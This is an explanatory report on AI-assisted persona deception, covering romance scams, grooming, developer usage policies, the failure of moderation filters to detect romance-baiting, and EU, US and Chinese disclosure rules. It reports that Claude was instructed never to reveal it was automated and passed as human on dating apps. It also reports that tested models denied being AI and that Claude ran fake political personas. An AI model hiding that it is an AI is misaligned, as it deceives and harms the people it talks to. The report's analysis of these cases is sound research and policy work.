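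OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect eight days later, ban grooming and "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but they don't define impersonation or mention invented personas. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users may not claim that ChatGPT's output "was human-generated when it was not".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans deceiving people by impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" without disclosing it. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, bans impersonating "another individual" without consent, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban.

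| Developer | Posing as a named person | Posing as a kind of person | Hiding the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned | Banned if the persona misleads people about origin, support or being human | Public chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| OpenAI | Banned | Not mentioned, but deceit and fraud are banned | Users may not present output as human-generated |
| Google | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Not mentioned, but deceptive actions are banned | Users may not claim, in order to deceive, that only a human created the output |
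| Meta (Llama 3 and 4) | Banned without consent | Not mentioned, but fraud and fake reviews are banned | Users may not present output as human-generated |

A fraudster who poses as a 60-year-old widow breaks all four policies, because each prohibits fraud. The woman who asks about brakes under a man's name is a harder case. Anthropic's ban, read literally, covers her if Claude helps her run the account, because it exempts only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. OpenAI's ban on "deceit" might cover her too. Google says it may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, which might protect a whistleblower. None of the four policies has an exception for people who hide their gender or age for their own safety, so these users depend on the companies choosing not to enforce the rules against them.

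Most rules on hiding AI use concern what a user claims. Someone who posts a reworded message without mentioning how she wrote it has not claimed that a human wrote it. For ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online for a user, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) also prohibits concealing AI's role.

The companies restrict author profiling as well. OpenAI bars users from classifying individuals by inferring sensitive attributes, and Meta bars them from inferring demographic information without legally required consent. A writer who asks a model to guess her age so that she can remove the clues in her text has given that consent.

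### Why a model cannot simply refuse

Acceptable use policies bind users, but whether a model obeys a forbidden request depends on its training. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how policy and model behavior were connected in two older models. The risks that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid closely matched those in its use policy, and Anthropic tested how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it mistook them for violations.

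A user might paste in "I would rather not go to my cousin's wedding, as I won't know anyone there" and ask the model to make it sound like a 14-year-old. The user could be a novelist who wants the line for her narrator or a groomer who wants to send it to a 14-year-old girl, and the model can't distinguish the two requests. Refusing wastes a little of the novelist's time, while complying may help the groomer.

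Refusal is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the inconvenience it causes. Let $p$ be the share of such requests that come from groomers, $H$ the average harm that refusing one of them prevents, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest user. The model should then refuse when

$$
pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}
$$

By this calculation, if $H$ is 10,000 times as large as $C$, the model should refuse everyone if more than about one request in 10,000 comes from a groomer.

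But $H$ counts only the harm that the refusal prevents. A refused groomer can try another model or write the line himself, as the teachers who fooled most pupils in the Isis project did. If only one refused groomer in 20 gives up, $H$ is a twentieth as large and the threshold rises to about one request in 500. Nobody has measured $p$ or the share of refused groomers who give up, so a developer has good reason to look for more evidence about the user before refusing.

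### Signals that could separate the two

A user's stated purpose is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it exposes only careless deceivers. It can also make people who protect children look suspicious. Researchers who simulate children to test chatbots and instructors who train undercover police officers need a convincing child's voice, and they may well mention grooming when they explain why.

Developers can infer more from a request that includes part of a live conversation. If a user pastes in a stranger's latest message and asks for a reply in a teenager's voice, someone is probably waiting to read that reply. But the user may be a novelist writing a chat scene, or a woman who wants to hide her age from a man who is harassing her. A deceiver can also hide the conversation by pasting in only his own draft.

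An account that maintains dozens of personas suggests an organized operation. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an operation that used Claude to run more than 100 personas, which engaged with thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X on behalf of paying clients. But game studios also need large casts of characters, and social scientists generate personas to stand in for survey respondents, so a high count doesn't prove deception. Counting personas also doesn't help detect a groomer, who needs only one.

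Requests for money or secrecy are the most closely tied to the harm, but they come late. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds' senior staff to keep handling payments even if models take over the rest of the work, so the developer might see weeks of friendly chat but never the request for money. Requests for secrecy can also be innocent, as when someone is planning a surprise party or a source needs a journalist's discretion.

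Combining signals reduces these errors. A request to sound 14 may be innocent, but it is much more suspicious alongside a real child's replies and an instruction to keep her parents from finding out. Developers should also require stronger evidence for actions with worse consequences, since a refusal would do a novelist little harm but a mistaken report to the police could harm her seriously. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic alerts the authorities when a minor may be at imminent risk of abuse.

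### What the safeguards missed

Gressel and colleagues tested whether filters that companies offer to developers could detect romance-baiting before the scammer asks for money. They could not ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues based on a scammer's playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers ran every message through the filters and counted a dialogue as flagged if at least one of its messages was flagged.

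| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Regular chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at 0.0% for all three filters. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did well on the other scams because those contain threats or obvious payment tricks. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language, which a scammer courting a victim has good reason to avoid.

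The 18.8% is not clear evidence of partial success, even though it is higher than the 0.4% for regular chats, because long dialogues give a filter many chances to flag a message by mistake. A seven-day dialogue at 40 turns a day has 280 turns, so a filter that wrongly flagged one message in about 1,300 would flag 18.8% of such dialogues.

A stricter filter might not solve the problem either, because one sensitive enough to catch scammers might also flag many honest couples. Almost everything in the early part of a romance scam is something an honest suitor would write. The experiment had no separate set of honest courtships for comparison.

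Gressel and colleagues also found that three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic never admitted to being AI when asked during the trials. All three are old by late-2026 standards, and their successors may do better. The researchers told the developers about both problems in August 2025, but in April 2026 Claude was still passing as human on the dating apps.

One proposal is for software to examine a whole conversation for a pattern, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. This suits the fraud much better than checking messages one at a time, but it works best for whoever can see the entire conversation. A model developer often can't, because workers may paste in only parts of it, and a dating site can't once the chat has moved elsewhere.

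### Choices in the design of a tool

Developers can build rewriting tools that make text neutral instead of swapping the writer's apparent gender or age. Emmery and colleagues' preference for leaving a profiler uncertain supports this, though they were concerned with privacy rather than fraud. Mukherjee and colleagues include impersonal rewriting among the uses for privacy and security, with an example that changes "I suggest we revise the current strategy" to "The suggestion is to revise the current strategy". Neutral text gives a fraudster no persona, but it also doesn't help a woman who needs readers to take her for a man, or a transgender writer who wants her text to sound female. A developer could offer the swap only on request, but deceivers could request it too.

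A company could go further and let users change only tone and formality. It might lose few customers, judging by the applications that Mukherjee and colleagues survey. These include making advertisements livelier, putting medical findings in plain language, making chatbots politer and removing insults from comments, none of which requires the text to sound like a particular gender or age. Mukherjee and colleagues do not propose this restriction when they discuss these uses.

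Removing the option to rewrite text as another gender or age would mostly stop casual misuse. Edits to tone and formality could still change how old a writer seems, because both are cues to age, and ordinary AI editing has made writers seem older to classifiers. The restriction would also be easy to undo in a trained system because, as Hu and Lee observed, most of the methods work with any labels. A general chatbot has no menu from which to remove the option. Novelists would lose a useful tool, though they, like fraudsters, could easily use a chatbot instead.

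Researchers can withhold demographic training data or finished models. This would stop few deceivers now that they can prompt a general-purpose model instead of training their own, though it might have mattered in 2018. Withholding data and models would mainly hinder people who study stereotypes or test whether privacy tools work.

Withholding makes more sense for a complete system built to deceive. Gressel and colleagues did not release the code or prompts for the agent that chatted with their volunteers, nor the scam playbook and interview transcripts. Verified researchers can apply for the code under ethical review. The team published the synthetic dialogues and the code for testing filters, so that others can check the filter results and try newer filters. This division seems sensible because defenders can use the public material and a scammer gains little from it.

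A review before release could apply the same reasoning to other projects. An ethics board normally considers whether an experiment might harm its participants, and the r/changemyview experiment shows why that matters. A release review would consider what strangers could do with the code that they could not already do with a chatbot. A prompt that makes text sound older adds very little, while software that runs hundreds of personas without supervision could add a great deal. However, reviews take time, and a cautious reviewer might block a tool for whistleblowers because it produces the same kind of text as a tool for fraud.

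### Watching accounts

Companies already review an account's history to some extent, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers, with restrictions for repeated violations. Meta's August 2026 terms for developers using its models through its API, which ConductAtlas reproduces, allow Meta to keep and process their content to detect violations.

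Monitoring can reveal, for example, that one operator runs 100 personas. Anthropic bans using agents to manage multiple accounts in order to evade detection. Users are harder to link when they spread their work over many accounts or disguise their location. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and 30 described workers reaching ChatGPT through VPNs, which mask a user's location.

Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy. A whistleblower who asks a model to disguise a memo gives the original to a company that may keep it, and a reviewer may read the memo if the system flags it. Companies will also close some accounts by mistake. OpenAI and Google both let users appeal, but an appeal may require a writer to explain why she was pretending to be someone else.

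### Models that anyone can download

A deceiver can avoid all this monitoring by running a model on his own computer. Meta can forbid impersonation in its policy for Llama 3, but it doesn't see what people type into their own copies and has no account to suspend. Rewriting doesn't require an especially capable model either, as Llama 2's paraphrases showed.

Gressel and colleagues accept that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. They still focus on the large developers because those companies host the most powerful models, which the syndicates already use. A syndicate that runs its own model has to pay for computers and people to maintain them, and cost had already kept the compounds from automating more of their chat.

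Fear of being watched also seems to influence which models the syndicates choose. Insiders said workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared government surveillance. Monitoring by a company is less frightening than monitoring by a state, and the syndicates used ChatGPT instead.

Restrictions like these hinder large operations most. If a business that runs thousands of personas through one developer's model loses access, its conversations stop until it rebuilds much of its system. Losing access barely affects an adult who is deceiving one child, because he can reword a few messages a day with a small model on a laptop or write them himself.

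## What should be disclosed, by whom and to whom

AI companies have no control over a man who rewrites messages on his own laptop, but a law or a website's rules could still require him to tell the people he writes to that they are talking to an AI, that an AI rewrote his words, or that he is not the gender or age he claims.

Disclosing that AI wrote a message and disclosing who sent it guard against different deceptions. People on the dating apps of 2026 needed to know that Claude was writing to them. Someone sending money to a supposed widow needs to know that the widow is a man of 25. A note that AI had polished his messages would not reveal this, since honest people use AI to polish their messages too. Tom MacMaster wrote Amina's posts without AI, so a truthful statement about AI use would not have exposed him.

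| Rule | Other party is an AI | AI rewrote the text | Writer's real gender or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Required unless obvious | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Not required | Hidden mark, with exceptions | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Not required | Visible label on some published text | Not required |
| California's bot law | Required if a bot would otherwise deceive people to make a sale or sway a vote | Not required | Not required |
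| China's labelling rules | Labels on the AI's output | Required for generated text | Not required |
| Fraud law | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty, but lying to obtain money is a crime |

### Article 50, clause by clause

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places different duties on providers (the companies that offer an AI system under their own name) and deployers (the people or organisations that use one). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each clause. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

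Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, if an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI by the first exchange at the latest. A line in the terms of use is not enough. The duty does not apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The second exception might cover a police chatbot that poses as a child to catch groomers.

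This clause covers only direct interaction with an AI, so a customer service worker who gets help from an AI and then answers the customer herself has nothing to disclose. A company still has this duty even if a human could step in. If some replies come from an AI and others from staff, the company must disclose the AI's replies unless people properly review them and send them as the main participants in the conversation. The gig workers on the dating apps, who tapped one of three replies suggested by a model, would be a hard case. They sent the messages, but tapping a suggested reply is probably not a proper review.

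AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing someone's correspondence, have to disclose that they are AI and who they are acting for.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate. Software must be able to detect the mark, but readers won't see it unless they run a detection tool. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission treats grammar correction, minor polishing and translation as exempt. Its examples of changes that need a mark include "paraphrasing or rewriting text that changes style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

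On a strict reading, that example does not cover a good demographic rewrite, which changes the style but keeps the meaning. But elsewhere the guidelines place editing outside the exception when it materially affects a text's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone could be enough to lose the exception. Making a man's message sound like a woman's changes its style, so the provider should probably mark it. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, and changing "biggest" to "largest" in one headline might still pass as polishing. Back-translation, which Adelani and colleagues used to neutralise text, consists of two translations, each of which would be exempt on its own.

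Article 50(3) concerns systems that use biometric data to recognise emotions or categorise people. It has little relevance to wording, though it might apply to software that estimates a user's age from a selfie.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to add a label that readers can see. For text, it covers only what they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety, and it includes opinions as well as facts. A lobbying firm that uses AI to rewrite its sockpuppets' arguments about a new law would therefore normally have to label those posts.

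A publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The public must be able to find out who that is, which would defeat a sockpuppet's purpose of hiding who is behind the text. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the review. A newspaper that uses AI to disguise a source's writing style should therefore do so before the editor's final check.

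Deployers' duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission applies this exemption to individuals who make deep fakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in a personal capacity and share them on social media. But anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz expects a narrow reading of the exemption.

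### The position in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. Deployers got no extra time. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

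The guidelines took longer to become official. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By 5 November, its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and available in 23 languages.

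Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which calls for providers to put an imperceptible watermark in text. The watermark is usually a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. Very short text is exempt. Providers must watermark ordinary text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), even though the watermark is less reliable in it than in very long text. To compensate, they may restrict the detection tool to verified experts.

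*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those who must have free and unlimited access to detection. A target of romance fraud is unlikely to belong to any of these groups. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

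The first draft of the code would have required deployers to distinguish text written by AI from text written with its help. The final version drops that requirement but offers optional icons for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-modified" content. If a deployer chooses a plain "AI" label instead, readers can't tell from the label whether AI wrote a post or only edited it.

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the code adequate. Companies that do not sign still have to obey the Act.

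### A man who writes as a woman

Suppose a man in Lyon tells someone on a dating app that he is a 30-year-old woman, and has a chatbot rewrite each message to match. The chatbot's provider must make sure he knows he is using an AI. The person he is courting has no right to be told about the AI, because he sends the messages himself. If he let an AI agent answer on its own, the agent would have to disclose to that person that it was an AI acting for him.

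The AI provider may have to mark the rewrites, but a dating message of 20 or 30 words is far too short to need a watermark. If the sender runs a downloaded model on his laptop, even a long message may have no mark. The marking duty covers finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but the Commission only encourages the makers of bare models to build marking in. The duty to label text visibly doesn't apply either, because private correspondence is not published text.

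The result is much the same if he is a professional fraudster in Cambodia. The Act covers deployers abroad who intend their output for people in the EU, but his messages are still private. If he instead posted as a woman in a public debate about abortion law, he would have to label his posts only if he was acting professionally, and the label would disclose his use of AI rather than his gender.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require the man in Lyon to disclose his gender. Its marking rules concern how a text was made, not who wrote it, and the European Commission adds that marking should not involve processing information about the creator. This benefits a person hiding from a stalker as much as it benefits him. However, complying with Article 50 does not make a deception lawful, and other laws still apply to him.

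### American disclosure laws

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower than Article 50(1). It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account where all or almost all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person, so a man who sends his own rewritten messages is not using one. The dating apps of 2026 could well have broken this law if they had users in California, because the personas kept people buying coins to continue chatting.

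Later state laws rely less on proving intent. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law requires notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Since January 2026, California has required similar notice for companion chatbots, with reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. These laws help people learn whether they are dealing with a human, but not how old that human is.

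The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies since April 2024. This rule covers a fraudster who poses as a bank but not one who poses as an invented widow. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, real or fictitious, which would cover the second case. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned businesses from creating or buying reviews by people who do not exist. A restaurant owner who has a model turn one favourable review into three by invented customers would break that rule even if the praise was deserved.

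### Fraud and grooming

A lie about gender or age can be fraud when the liar uses it to obtain money or property. Prosecutors can charge an online romance fraudster with wire fraud in the United States or fraud by false representation in England, whether or not he used AI. A woman who asks about brakes under a man's name commits neither offence, because she takes no money or property from anyone.

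Grooming laws mostly concern what an adult does to a child, and the adult's honesty about his age is no defence. In England, an adult commits an offence by communicating sexually with a child under 16 for sexual gratification, whatever age he claims to be. American federal law makes it a crime to use the internet to entice a minor into illegal sexual activity.

In Australia in 2007, a man of about 50 murdered 15-year-old Carly Ryan after posing online as a young musician. Senator Nick Xenophon later proposed making it an offence to misrepresent one's age to a minor in certain circumstances. Parliament instead passed Carly's Law in 2017, which punishes adults who use the internet to prepare or plan to harm a child under 16, so police can act before a meeting takes place. Lying about one's age can be part of the evidence, but the law does not criminalise adults merely for understating their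 age in an online game.

### China's labels

China goes further than the EU in requiring visible labels. Since September 2025, providers of text-generation services have generally had to add a notice to the text they produce, and people who post AI-generated content online have had to declare it. Files also carry hidden labels, which platforms check so they can warn readers of suspected AI content. A user can ask a provider for output without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request.

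These rules require disclosure of AI use but not of the writer's identity. China addresses this partly by requiring users to register with platforms under their real names, even if other users see only a pseudonym. This makes both fraudsters and dissidents easier to trace. The Cyberspace Administration of China also runs recurring clean-up campaigns that press platforms to act against accounts with false personas.

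### Rules on platforms and in research

Websites can require disclosures that the law does not. Facebook asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life, while Reddit allows pseudonyms but forbids deceptive impersonation. A forum for breast cancer patients could reasonably require members to be honest about whether they have had the disease, without asking for their names.

Dating apps have a stronger reason to require honesty about gender and age, because users choose whom to meet partly based on these traits. Tinder, for example, forbids users to pretend to be someone else. Apps have been slower to settle what users should disclose about AI help. *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps* (Fike, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute in which 26% of singles used AI to help with their dating lives, more than four times the share a year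 earlier.

If a quarter of users get some help from AI, a label for AI help would appear on many honest profiles and give readers little information about any of them. An app could instead require users to disclose when software sends messages without their approval. Their matches would then know whether a person is taking part in the conversation, which is what they most need to know about the use of AI.

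The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception in research only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. It forbids deception that researchers can expect to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data. Gressel and colleagues told their volunteers at the end of the week that one partner had been an AI. The Reddit users whom the Zurich researchers debated had not agreed to take part in any study.

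The AI Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, including those used to test whether people can tell an AI from a human. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, so the exemption does not permit experiments on people who have not consented.

### Whether labels reduce trust in honest writers

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can greatly change their behaviour. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold about as much as skilled staff did, but disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a person, which is a good reason to tell them. The lost sales also give dishonest sellers a good reason to hide that the caller is a chatbot.

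Labelling text as AI-assisted can make readers trust honest writers less. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Readers trusted hosts about equally whether they believed that people had written all the profiles or that AI had. When they believed the profiles were a mixture, they put less trust in hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written. Real platforms contain such a mixture, so a 70-year-old woman who discloses that a chatbot tidied her English may be trusted less than other users who disclose nothing.

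Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found a similar penalty across 13 experiments, in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. An honest writer who expects to be found out is therefore better off disclosing, but otherwise has a reason to keep quiet. Neither study involved messages rewritten to sound like another gender or age, and readers might react more strongly to that than to help with grammar.

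In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) cites evidence from NIST that people distrust even authentic content more when its record of origin appears falsified or incomplete than when it has no record. An honest writer could therefore lose readers' trust if an app damaged a hidden mark in her text. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will increasingly forge or corrupt such records as more organisations adopt them, but has not yet tested this.

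Few deceivers are likely to label themselves. The studio behind the dating apps instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, and the Zurich accounts broke a forum rule against undisclosed AI content. These are only two cases, and both involve people who were caught. But a romance fraudster willing to commit a serious crime has little reason to fear a penalty for omitting a label.

Labels would mislead readers if only honest writers used them. Suppose that AI rewrites 10,000 messages, of which 100 come from false personas, and that honest writers label 90% of theirs while deceivers label none. All 8,910 labelled messages would be honest. Readers who treated the label as a warning would distrust only honest people, while the 100 deceptive messages would go unnoticed among the unlabelled ones. A hidden mark added by the provider partly avoids this because deceivers don't choose whether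 to add it, though they can still evade it by using short messages or another model.

### A broad duty or a narrow one

Supporters of broad disclosure argue that readers should be able to decide how much weight to give a message. The AI Act's rules are meant to let people make informed decisions and to reduce large-scale deception. A broad duty is also easier to enforce than one that depends on intent. A regulator can check whether a chatbot identifies itself, but may need months of records to prove that its operator meant to defraud anyone, and by the time it has proof, the victims have usually lost their money.

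Supporters of a narrow duty to disclose reply that most people who rewrite their words deceive nobody about anything that matters. If the rule covered all of them, immigrants who correct their grammar and women avoiding harassment would face the penalty that Schilke and Reimann measured, while fraudsters would ignore the rule. On this view, which follows Narayanan and Kapoor's case for regulating use, the law should punish the fraud or the grooming rather than the rewriting.

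The two sides disagree less when each disclosure is considered separately. A broad duty is easy to defend for chatbots and agents that talk to people on their own. Unlike a person, an AI doesn't need to hide its identity from a stalker. The notice is also a small burden, and the company that runs the system can build it in. Luo and colleagues' study of customers shows that this information matters to people. California's intent requirement therefore seems too narrow, since someone confiding in a supposed friend has an interest in the truth even if nobody is selling anything.

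Requiring a visible label on every text that AI has reworded is much harder to justify, because it would burden many honest writers and identify few deceivers. The AI Act requires hidden marks for substantial rewriting and visible labels for some published text, which is a reasonable compromise. Its weakness is that neither reaches the target of a long private chat, who has the most to lose.

People should have a duty to be truthful about their gender and age once someone else acts on a false claim about either, because hiding them is no longer defensible at that point. The man in Lyon therefore owes his match the truth about his gender before they meet, whether or not AI wrote any of his messages.

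### People whom forced disclosure would expose

A general duty to disclose one's gender would require an official way to determine each person's gender. Identity documents list the wrong gender for some transgender people, which would also be a problem for a gender credential. A rule that compared the style of a text with the writer's registered sex would treat a transgender woman who is registered as male, and whose rewritten messages sound female, the same as the man in Lyon.

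A rule against false identities can harm people who are not deceiving anyone. In 2014 Facebook locked drag performers and others out of their accounts after users reported their names as false. Transgender people and people hiding from abusive partners were among those at risk. Facebook apologised, and in 2015 it began asking users who reported a name for more detail and letting the person reported explain any special circumstances. But some of these people could explain only by telling Facebook what they wanted to keep private.

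Even a duty to disclose only when the consequences are serious can be hard to apply fairly. In *McNally* (2013), England's Court of Appeal held that deception about gender can invalidate consent to sexual activity. The defendant had first met the complainant online while presenting as a boy. Critics fear the ruling could expose transgender people to prosecution for not disclosing their history to a partner. People are entitled to decide whom to be intimate with, but that principle does not settle whether a transgender man who calls himself a man has deceived anyone.

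Pseudonymous writers face a similar risk from Article 50(4). A dissident who blogs about her government as a private individual and uses AI to disguise her style does not have to label her posts. If readers begin to pay her regularly, she may count as a professional. She would then have to label the posts as AI-manipulated, which could make readers doubt her reports, or rely on the exception for text with an editor. The European Commission says the public should be able to find the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or "function". The word "function" might let her give an address for "the editor" instead of her name, but she would be relying on a single word in guidelines that do not bind a court.

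Requiring AI agents to reveal whom they act for could also expose people. A woman who has left a violent husband might want an agent to arrange flat viewings without giving her name. The guidelines do not specify whether the agent could say only that it acts for "a private client". Landlords have good reason to know that they are dealing with an AI, and to learn who the tenant is before signing a lease, but they do not need the tenant's identity at the first message.

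A platform can reduce these dangers by checking information about its users without showing it all to others, much as some credentials prove only a person's age range. A support group could let members explain privately to a moderator why they use another name. People must then trust the platform or the moderator with a secret, which a dissident may have good reason not to do, so a site that doesn't need to know someone's gender or age is safer if it never asks.
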